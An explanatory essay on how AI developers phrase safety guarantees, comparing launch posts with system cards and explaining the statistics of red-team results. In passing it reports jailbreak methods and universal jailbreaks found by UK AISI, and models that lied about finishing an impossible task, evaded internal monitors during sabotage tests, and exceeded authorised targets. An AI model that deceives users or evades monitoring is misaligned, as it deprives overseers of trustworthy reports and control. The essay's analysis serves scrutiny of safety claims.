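# How AI developers word public safety guarantees and what happens when they fail

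## What counts as a public safety guarantee

When a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model, it usually publishes something about how safe the model is, which can range from one word in an announcement to a few hundred pages of test results. "Assurance" is a useful general term for a developer's public statement that a system is safe, or safe in some respect. "Guarantee" is a stronger word and fits only assurances made without qualification.

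Customers, journalists and officials rely on developers' assurances partly because they have little other information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and how well the protective measures work.

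### Models, safeguards and attacks

A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Releasing it means letting other people use it. Many developers keep the model on their own computers and let the public use it through a website or a paid connection. Others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Strictly speaking, most people use a system, which is the model plus a chat window, filters and other software.

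Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers limit who gets access, watch for suspicious use and train the model to refuse certain requests. They also add classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. In a post on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic describes using all of these together. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, as a "safety margin" that it can widen or narrow. A single model can also be released with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity tasks. A safety claim about "the model" may therefore be true of only one configuration.

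A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues' examples include writing the request in Morse code, asking in Swahili, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions spread over separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, in which one method works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Testers define "universal" differently. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* applies the word to jailbreaks that work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. Davies' *State of Jailbreaks* describes work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release. Davies uses the word for a method that gets a user through a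 harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. A trick that gets a model to answer fifty unrelated one-line harmful questions might meet the first definition but not the second.

Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Some also run a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to outsiders who report a weakness. OpenAI recently raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

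Developers publish their safety test results in two main documents. The launch post announces a model's release and mostly describes what the model can do. The system card is a longer technical document that reports the safety tests and their limits.

### How a test result reaches the public

In a hypothetical case, a developer hires eight outside specialists to attack a new model before release. They write in English, work for 200 hours and try to get help with 50 dangerous chemistry tasks. They make 2,000 attempts, and the safeguards stop 1,900 of them. The best single method works on 31 of the 50 tasks, but the developer had decided beforehand to call a method universal only if it worked on at least 40. The classifier runs on its strictest setting throughout the test.

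| Stage | Wording | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory record | All of the above, plus the text of every attack | Nothing |
| Technical report | "Safeguards blocked 1,900 of 2,000 attempts by eight specialists in 200 hours (English only, strictest classifier setting). No method reached our threshold for universality, 40 of 50 tasks. The best reached 31." | The attacks themselves, since publishing them would help attackers |
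| System card | "In 200 hours of expert red-teaming, safeguards blocked 95% of attempts. Testers found no universal jailbreak." | The threshold, the 31 tasks, the language, the classifier setting |
| Launch post | "Blocks 95% of dangerous chemistry requests. Outside experts found no universal jailbreak." | The hours, and the fact that the 95% counts attack attempts |
| News headline | "New AI model cannot be jailbroken, says developer" | The 5%, the word "universal", and the gap between not finding and not existing |

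Most of these cuts are easy to defend individually, such as leaving a classifier setting out of a headline. The most serious omission is probably the 31 tasks. A method that works on well over half of the listed tasks is the fact here most likely to change a careful reader's mind, and it is already missing from the second document the public might read. Changing "attempts" to "requests" is a smaller edit but also a harmful one. A person whose request is refused can rephrase it and try again, so the safeguards may stop far fewer than 95% of determined people.

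Real documents go through similar steps. Anthropic (2026) condenses its system cards into short "accessible highlights" on a website. News reports also have to choose what to emphasize. UK AISI found that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, and that the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models. Computer Weekly reported both findings, and either alone would make an accurate headline. Sometimes a qualification is added after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and expanded its account of the limits of the alignment tests on September 9, so anyone who had quoted the first version would have needed to check the revised one.

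### Six kinds of assurance

A claim is falsifiable if, as worded, a stated observation could show it to be false. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to distinguish science from pseudo-science. Popper (1962) argued in *Science* that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars seen close to the sun during an eclipse would appear slightly out of place, and it would have been refuted if they had not. Soothsayers, by contrast, make predictions so vague that they "can hardly fail". A reader can apply Popper's test to a launch post by asking what each sentence rules out, without accepting his whole philosophy of science.

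Some guarantees are absolute, such as "Our assistant is safe." Read at full strength, this is a universal statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of favourable cases can prove such a statement, but one genuine counter-instance refutes it. A single user who gets working instructions for a nerve agent would be enough. But the developer can retreat to a weaker sense of "safe". Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system as its being *unlikely* to cause harm, and one bad answer does not refute that. Popper's remedy was for everyone to agree before the test on which observations would count as a refutation. A bare "safe" comes with no such agreement, so the developer can decide afterwards how much it meant.

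A comparative assurance ("our safest model yet") would be false if the older model did better on the same test, but developers seldom name the test when they make the claim. If a new model improves on eight measures out of ten and gets worse on the other two, whether it is the "safest" depends on how the measures are weighted. The comparison also doesn't show how safe the model is. A model that fails against 30% of attacks is safer than one that fails against 60%, but it still fails often. OpenAI made this kind of claim when it called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model". In a separate safety overview, OpenAI compared it with a named predecessor on particular kinds of request, which is easier to check.

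Someone who repeats the test behind a measured assurance, such as "blocks 95% of harmful requests", and gets 70% has shown the claim to be false, or at least fragile. But repeating the test requires the same requests, the same version of the system and the same rule for scoring an answer as harmful, which outsiders often lack. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, in some cases because the results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or on very large computing budgets. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

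An absence claim reports that a search found nothing, as in "Our testers found no universal jailbreak." Strictly, this is false only if the testers did find one, so it remains true if someone else finds one later. Readers tend to take it to mean "there is no universal jailbreak", which the search does not establish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the general point: failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

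The value of a claim that a flaw is absent depends on how hard the testers looked, and some testers report their effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in dollars and reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that drew cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two reports are compatible because FAR.AI made no claim about what a better-funded or luckier attacker would find.

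Process assurances, such as "Outside experts tested the model for six weeks before release," describe what the developer did. This example is falsifiable, because it would be false if the testing lasted two weeks or the experts were employees. But it would still be true if the experts had found serious dangers, so it doesn't rule out the harms that worry readers. Similarly, announcing a bug bounty is weak evidence that anyone is fixing the flaws people report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support public programmes for reporting ways around safeguards, but warn that handling the reports can take considerable effort and that a developer needs sound basic security first.

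The last kind states a purpose, such as "Our filters are designed to prevent help with weapons." A user who gets such help has not refuted it, because filters can fail to do what they were designed to do. Only evidence about the design would refute it, such as an internal memo showing that the filters never covered weapons. Purpose claims are useful when they are specific. Anthropic lists at length which cybersecurity requests Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to block, so a reader can tell a failure from a deliberate gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to turn rules of use into requirements for their safeguards. "Users are not allowed to" launch cyberattacks with the model becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to", ideally with a note of which attackers the developer has in mind and what it is assuming. A successful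 attack within those terms would count as a failure.

### How an assurance fails

The clearest failure is a statement that was false when the developer made it. In the invented case, this would have happened if the best method had worked on 45 of the 50 tasks and the developer had still written "no universal jailbreak" in the launch post. Proving that a statement was false when made usually requires the laboratory's records, which outsiders rarely see.

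Sometimes the statement is true only of the version tested, not the one released. After the specialists finish testing, the developer may find that its strict classifier is turning away chemistry students and relax it before launch. The 95% figure then describes a version that was never released. This need not involve bad faith. Developers often adjust classifiers, and Anthropic warns that its own may change in response to feedback and experience.

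An assurance can also be true when a developer makes it and become false when a new attack is found. The AI Security Institute cautions that safeguards robust enough at release may not stay so as new jailbreaks develop, and it recommends regular reassessment. In such cases the developer's original statement was honest, and any fault lies in leaving it on the website in the present tense.

These three failures can look identical from the outside. If a researcher posts a working jailbreak a month after launch, the public cannot tell whether the testers had already seen it, whether it works because the classifier was relaxed, or whether nobody had thought of it before. An assurance that includes its date, the version tested and the effort spent on testing would help the public distinguish between these explanations.

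A statement can be literally true but misleading. In the invented case, "no universal jailbreak" is accurate, but a reader may wrongly assume that an attacker has to start afresh on each task, when one method works on 31 of them. Legal tests for misleading statements often depend on this gap between the literal meaning and the impression it leaves. Placement can mislead readers, just as omission can. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed that, in UK testing, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula objected that the card reported this and other regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and found comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

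Finally, an assurance may be too vague to fail. "We put safety at the heart of everything we build" is compatible with any behaviour by any model. Warnings can also be too vague. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections of model cards, the documents that accompany downloadable models, often rely on phrases such as "may generate harmful content" without giving the test procedure, the failures observed or the kinds of attack under which safety breaks down. That phrase applies equally to a model that produces harmful content once a year and one that does so every hour.

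A developer can also make a guarantee vague after it has been challenged. Popper complained of theorists who responded to a failed prediction by reinterpreting the theory until it fitted, which saved the theory but lost it its standing as science. A developer does much the same if it responds to a published jailbreak by raising its threshold for "universal" from 40 tasks to 50. Outsiders can detect the change only if the developer had already published the figure of 40, and in the invented case neither the system card nor the launch post included it.

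## What launch announcements and their fine print say

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, according to its internal tests. That sentence doesn't give GPT-3.5's response rate, so readers can't tell from it how often GPT-4 responded to such requests. If GPT-3.5 responded to half of them, GPT-4 responded to 9%. If GPT-3.5 responded to 5%, GPT-4 responded to 0.9%.

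Launch posts since then have often left out the number. In November 2025 Google announced Gemini 3 as "our most secure model yet", and Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 the "most robustly aligned model" it had released. (A model is aligned, roughly, if it behaves as its developer intends.) xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one the next month. OpenAI's documents from 2026 are the most useful to read closely, because each release came with both a launch post and a system card that readers can compare.

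### The main sentences compared

The table quotes four OpenAI documents: the launch post *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 23, 2026), the post *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 26, 2026), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026), and the *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026). Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. The last row covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, with figures from The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). "Not given" means the sentence lacks the detail, which may still appear elsewhere in the same document.

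| Assurance | Kind | Compared with | Attacker and effort | Version tested | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google on Gemini 3: "our most secure model yet" | Comparative | Earlier Google models | Not given | Not given | An earlier model doing better on an agreed security test |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.5: "most robustly aligned model" so far | Comparative | Earlier Anthropic models | Not given | Not given | An earlier model behaving better on an agreed test |
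| OpenAI on GPT-5.5: "our strongest set of safeguards to date" | Comparative | Earlier OpenAI safeguards | Not given | Not given | Older safeguards stopping more of the same attacks |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.5: "industry-leading safeguards for this level of cyber capability" | Comparative | Unnamed rivals | Not given | Not given | Very little, without a named rival or measure |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol: "our most robust safety stack to date" | Comparative | Earlier OpenAI safeguards | Not given | Not given | Older safeguards stopping more of the same attacks |
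| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol: blocks "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" | Measured, comparative | "Previous models" | Not given | Not given | A recount on the same activity giving a much lower ratio |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.6: one attack's success rate fell from 10.0% to 0% | Measured | The same system before fixes | OpenAI's own automated attacker | Before and after fixes | The same attack getting through again |
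| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra: "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol" | Comparative | A named predecessor | Internal and external testing, hours not given | Not given | Sol holding up better against the same attacks |
| Moonshot on Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking-test score cut from 90.5% to 81% | Measured | The score without the cut | None, since the test measures ability | Not given | The released model scoring well above 81% |

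Most of these comparisons are with the company's own earlier products, so they don't help someone choose between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the model's first system card, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, so readers often can't tell whether a score is good. "Industry-leading" does compare a company with its competitors, but a US court might well treat it as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on.

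An older model used as a point of comparison can change while keeping its name. In the GPT-5.5 system card that OpenAI published in April, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 at resisting malicious instructions hidden in data from connectors, which link the model to outside services, worse than GPT-5.4's 0.998. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported a score of 1.000 for GPT-5.5 on the same test. The scores for three older models are identical in both tables, so the likeliest explanation is that GPT-5.5 had changed and the test had not. OpenAI does warn that its comparison figures come from recent snapshots of older models and may vary slightly, but a reader who wants to know whether a new model beats an old one still needs to know which version of the old one was tested. The new model's name can be ambiguous too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company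 released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August while people using Codex, its coding agent, stayed on the July version. Both versions are called GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI distinguishes them by month.

The "ten times" figure is the most concrete number among OpenAI's headline claims and probably the easiest to misread. It measures how much *potentially* harmful activity the safeguards block, so it could result from catching ten times as many attackers or from blocking many innocent security engineers. OpenAI acknowledges the second possibility in the same passage, where it calls the approach conservative, warns of friction for benign users, and offers them a way to retry a blocked request on a weaker model. The sentence with the figure does not include the share of the extra blocks that were correct.

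OpenAI applies "most robust" to its whole stack of safeguards, and it may be right. But it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol alone, with the production filters off, resists jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. On a test of severe biological requests, the share of acceptable answers fell from 0.958 to 0.943, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Any improvement must therefore come mostly from the filters and monitoring around the model, which a developer can loosen after launch.

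### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. In the launch post, it described its "strongest set of safeguards to date" and said it had worked with external experts for months to develop and test them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) opens with the same phrase about safeguards. A paragraph in the card's ninth chapter covers what UK AISI found when it tested the safeguards against cyberattack requests.

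UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It drew forbidden output on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in agentic settings, where the model works through many steps with software tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but it launched the model without UK AISI's confirmation that the final configuration was effective. A configuration issue in the version OpenAI provided had prevented UK AISI from verifying this.

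All of this is consistent with the headline. If GPT-5.4's safeguards would have fallen in two hours, GPT-5.5's were stronger, and "strongest" was true. But the six hours it took to break them shows how strong they were, which is more useful for most readers to know.

In the card's next paragraph, OpenAI describes separate testing campaigns by outside red-teamers and concludes that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". OpenAI doesn't claim that this includes the UK AISI jailbreak mentioned a few lines earlier, though a hurried reader could assume it does. The result also concerns attacks the testers had already handed over, and a filter can be trained to stop those while still missing reworded versions.

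OpenAI deserves credit for promptly publishing the finding. The contents page of its April 23 card lists the UK AISI test, so anyone could read about it on launch day. The launch post's safety passages mention external testing and link to the card but leave out the result.

A less noticed gap between the GPT-5.5 launch post and system card concerns honesty. In the launch post, OpenAI invites users to give the model a messy task and "trust it to plan, use tools, check its work". The evaluation company Apollo Research gave a near-final version of the model an impossible programming task. OpenAI reports in the system card that the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Few real tasks are impossible by design, and Apollo saw no deception on its other tests of covert action. But users who have stopped checking the model's work would want to know about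 the 29% figure.

### GPT-5.6 and the repeated jailbreaks

At the US government's request, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26. It released the model generally on July 9. OpenAI described the safeguards in both system cards as "our most robust yet".

The June post supports the claim by citing the computing time OpenAI put into an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search used over 700,000 hours, equivalent to about 80 years on one standard AI chip. The preview card reports the results, measured by how many tasks an attacker could complete in CyberGym, a set of hacking problems. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the best jailbreak the search found and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never succeeded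 after further fixes.

That zero applies to only one attack. OpenAI acknowledges this in the same passage, writing that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. It also reported that, on a deliberately hard set of examples, its monitors for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the risky biology cases but, in the July card, only 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity cases.

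The preview card's chapter on safeguards has no results from UK AISI. Those results appear in the July card, which OpenAI had promised to update for the general release. By then, UK AISI had reported jailbreaks over several rounds of testing, and OpenAI had improved the system in response. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain "in all rounds thus far", often within hours. It doesn't say how many rounds there were, when they took place or what each one found, so outsiders can't tell whether jailbreaks were getting harder to find, which would have been the best available evidence for the claim "most robust yet".

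These were universal jailbreaks, the kind OpenAI considers most serious. OpenAI reasons in the card that real harm in cybersecurity takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a new trick for each exchange, the chance of success falls with every step. For example, if each trick works 90% of the time and one failure ends the attempt, a 50-step attack succeeds about 0.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same method keeps working. OpenAI says some of UK AISI's jailbreaks allowed long tasks in finding software flaws and building attacks on them, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

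The same card opens with the six most important things to know, one of which is that OpenAI designed its safeguards so that an attacker who completes one step will still be unable to get the model to allow severe harm. The UK AISI result is compatible with this as a statement of purpose, but it makes the claim look much less reliable as a prediction.

OpenAI's wording about fixes also varies. Four private testing organisations had access from June 3, and OpenAI writes that all findings from their work "were mitigated before launch". For UK AISI's findings, it writes that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks". The second statement would be true even if some of that work had failed. The work may have succeeded completely, and the wording may differ only because two people drafted it. But OpenAI uses the weaker wording for the stronger tester, and it adds that UK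 AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The headline can fairly be defended on the grounds that UK AISI had advantages no criminal would have. It could read the monitoring system's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider without this access would probably need much longer. Access also affects the comparison between the six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6. OpenAI describes the testers' access only for the later model, and if they saw more the second time, equal hours could mean a stronger system, so the similar figures don't show that nothing improved.

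When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it said there was "no such thing as perfect security" and that people would discover new jailbreaks, as quoted by IT Brief UK. That is honest, but it is true of every model on the market. OpenAI left out of its list of six that a government tester had succeeded every time it tried to jailbreak GPT-5.6. It did include other bad news in the list, admitting in the first item that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users ask for more often than GPT-5.5 did.

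### A comparison that comes out both ways

The safety overview for GPT-6 Astra is better in some respects. OpenAI names a predecessor and gives figures for at least one test, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The main list also includes a clear regression in Astra's monitorability, which means that people and programs reading the model's written reasoning are less likely to catch it doing something wrong. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

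OpenAI lists those two findings separately, but they need to be read together. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said it judged GPT-5.6's misalignment in coding work by reading the model's reasoning. If it flagged Astra's behaviour in the same way, some of the drop could come from Astra writing down less of the reasoning that would incriminate it. OpenAI's other tests found Astra better at staying within its authorised limits, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Still, the possibility is a reason to trust the halving less than its sample size would suggest.

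Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shortened all of this on television to the company's "most aligned model ever", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. On September 28, less than four weeks after the launch, UK AISI announced that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target depends on.) Both claims can be true, since Astra can be better aligned than earlier models on most tests and still do worse on this one.

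### A number with its price

Moonshot said it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

This wording is easier to dispute than "our strongest safeguards" because it gives the size of the effect. It also shows what Moonshot gave up, since the same knowledge helps people who defend networks. Readers can work out that even after a cut of 9.5 points, the new model is still 48 points above the old one, which the company might have preferred not to draw attention to. A customer who heard only that Moonshot had reduced its model's hacking skills might think the new model was safer than the old one.

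Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so outsiders with enough hardware can test the released model. To check the 90.5% figure, they would also need a version without the data filtering. Anyone can also train the public model further and perhaps restore the missing knowledge. UK AISI studied this kind of filtering in openly released protein models and found it effective, but not necessarily durable against further training. Protein modeling is very different from hacking, so this finding is only weak evidence about Kimi.

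### Terms of use and securities filings

In a footnote to the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI states that its terms of use apply to all its services. The 2024 version of those terms supplied the service "as is", with no warranty that it would be accurate or free of errors. It capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. The launch post described the safeguards as the strongest to date, but the 2024 terms did not promise that any safeguard would work.

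Securities filings also contain warnings, because companies that sell shares to the US public must describe the main risks to investors. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, warned in its 2024 annual report that content from AI systems might be offensive, illegal or otherwise harmful.

Lawyers write the warnings in the fine print to cover everything that might go wrong, and companies reuse them from year to year, so they aren't necessarily more candid than the announcements. "Otherwise harmful" is no easier to refute than "industry-leading". Such terms of use are also standard across the software business, even for products that work very well. The contrast between the announcements and the fine print mainly shows which promises a company is willing to be held to, which is useful for a buyer to know but doesn't measure the safeguards. The system cards are more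 informative than either because they contain results that could have come out differently.

Dated documents can sometimes also show what a company knew. OpenAI published UK AISI's jailbreak result on the same day it advertised GPT-5.5's safeguards as its strongest, so it had the result when it made the claim. Testing the claim would require running the same set of attacks on the old and new systems. Finding out whether the people who wrote the launch post believed it, or had even read chapter nine, would require internal emails or testimony.

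## What a test result can and cannot support

Some of the most impressive results in launch posts and system cards are failure rates of zero. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. How much a 0% result supports depends first on the number of trials, which OpenAI's sentence reporting the result doesn't include.

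### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails on some fixed share p of requests, and a tester tries n requests picked independently and at random. Each request passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at results that would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

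p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
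| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with 30,000 failures across ten million comparable requests. To lower the upper bound to one expected failure in those ten million requests, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The true failure rate may be lower than the upper bound, or even zero, so the bound isn't a best guess. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, gives a central estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials, or about 0.1% after 1,000. It treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test, which is probably too pessimistic for a system that engineers have spent months hardening.

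A result of zero failures can be strong evidence that one model does better than another on a test, but weak evidence that it rarely fails. If OpenAI had run only ten trials, a model that overstepped 48% of the time, as Sol did, would have passed all of them about 0.14% of the time, so ten would have been enough to show that Astra did better on this test. But ten passes would also have been compatible with Astra overstepping on a quarter of such tasks. OpenAI presumably ran far more than ten trials. It cautioned in its September 9 revision of Astra's system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

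### When an attacker chooses the requests

The rule of three requires trials that are independent and resemble the requests the system will receive after release. Ordinary use can come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but attacks usually don't.

Red-teamers often try many variations on a few ideas. Suppose they test 100 rewordings of each of ten tricks, and all rewordings of a trick succeed or fail together. Their 1,000 attempts amount to ten independent trials. If none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give. Real attempts fall between full independence and full dependence, and the number of attempts doesn't show how dependent they are.

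Attackers also choose their requests. If a safeguard fails on one prompt in a billion, a tester who samples a million prompts at random has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the bad one. An attacker who finds it by studying the system can send it every time, with a failure rate of 100%. Average-case robustness is how well a system works over a stated mix of requests, while worst-case robustness is how well it works against the most effective request an attacker could construct. A claim such as "blocks 95% of harmful requests" describes the average case and implies almost nothing about the worst case.

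People can also reuse a successful attack. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, many people who could not have invented it will send it. The average measured before release then no longer applies, because the mix of requests has changed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that worst-case testing, which searches deliberately for failures, can find ones too rare to matter in practice and miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. The average is probably the better measure for bad cooking advice, but the worst case within an attacker's means matters more for help with a nerve agent, where one success could be catastrophic.

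An attacker needs no special skill to try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that blocks 95% of attempts gives an attacker a better than even chance after 14 tries and a 95% chance after 59. Assuming independence may overstate the danger, since some requests will fail however often someone repeats them. A developer that watches for suspicious use may also close the account by the twentieth try. Still, Jones and colleagues cite work by Hughes and colleagues (2024) showing that the share of test requests that break a model grows predictably with the number of attempts.

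### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model can pass a test and still sometimes produce the behaviour being tested for. If a tester sends a prompt once and the model refuses, the tester records a pass, whether the model would have complied one time in fifty or one time in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that a sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability.

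They then used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is (the top 1 in 100, the top 1 in 1,000 and so on).
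4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 works one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by one third, from 6 to 4. It would fall by another third to about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000, and again to about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would work roughly one time in 60, even though the tester may have seen no failures in the first 1,000.

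Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly used the probability of one specific harmful output as a substitute for judging full answers, which takes more computation. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries, instead of only the most dangerous ones, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250.

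Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for telltale keywords. Their predictions of when the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

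Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. For example, if each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. Their forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

This forecast is much more informative than a count of zero, but it covers only more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or changes in what users ask for. They checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. The line is also fitted to ten data points, so a different test set can change its slope.

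### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Researchers can sometimes prove that no attack of a certain kind will work, without trying any. They call this certified robustness. One of the best-known methods is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* for programs that label images.

The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the program label them all, and goes with the most common label. If an attacker alters the original image slightly, the noisy copies of the altered image will look much like the noisy copies of the original, so the vote can't change much. When the winning label gets a share p of the vote, above one half, it is certain to stay the winner for every alteration smaller than

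R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If σ is 0.5 and the winning label gets 99% of the vote, R is about 1.16. This covers every alteration within that distance, including ones nobody has thought of.

The defender has to estimate p by sampling, which leaves a small chance of error that Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. The statistics of independent trials apply here because the defender, not the attacker, draws the noise.

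The guarantee is narrow, though. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for 49% of images against alterations smaller than 0.5. A standard image for such a program consists of about 150,000 numbers, each from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 0.5 could change one of those numbers by half its range, or all of them by about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. A proof at that size doesn't cover rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object.

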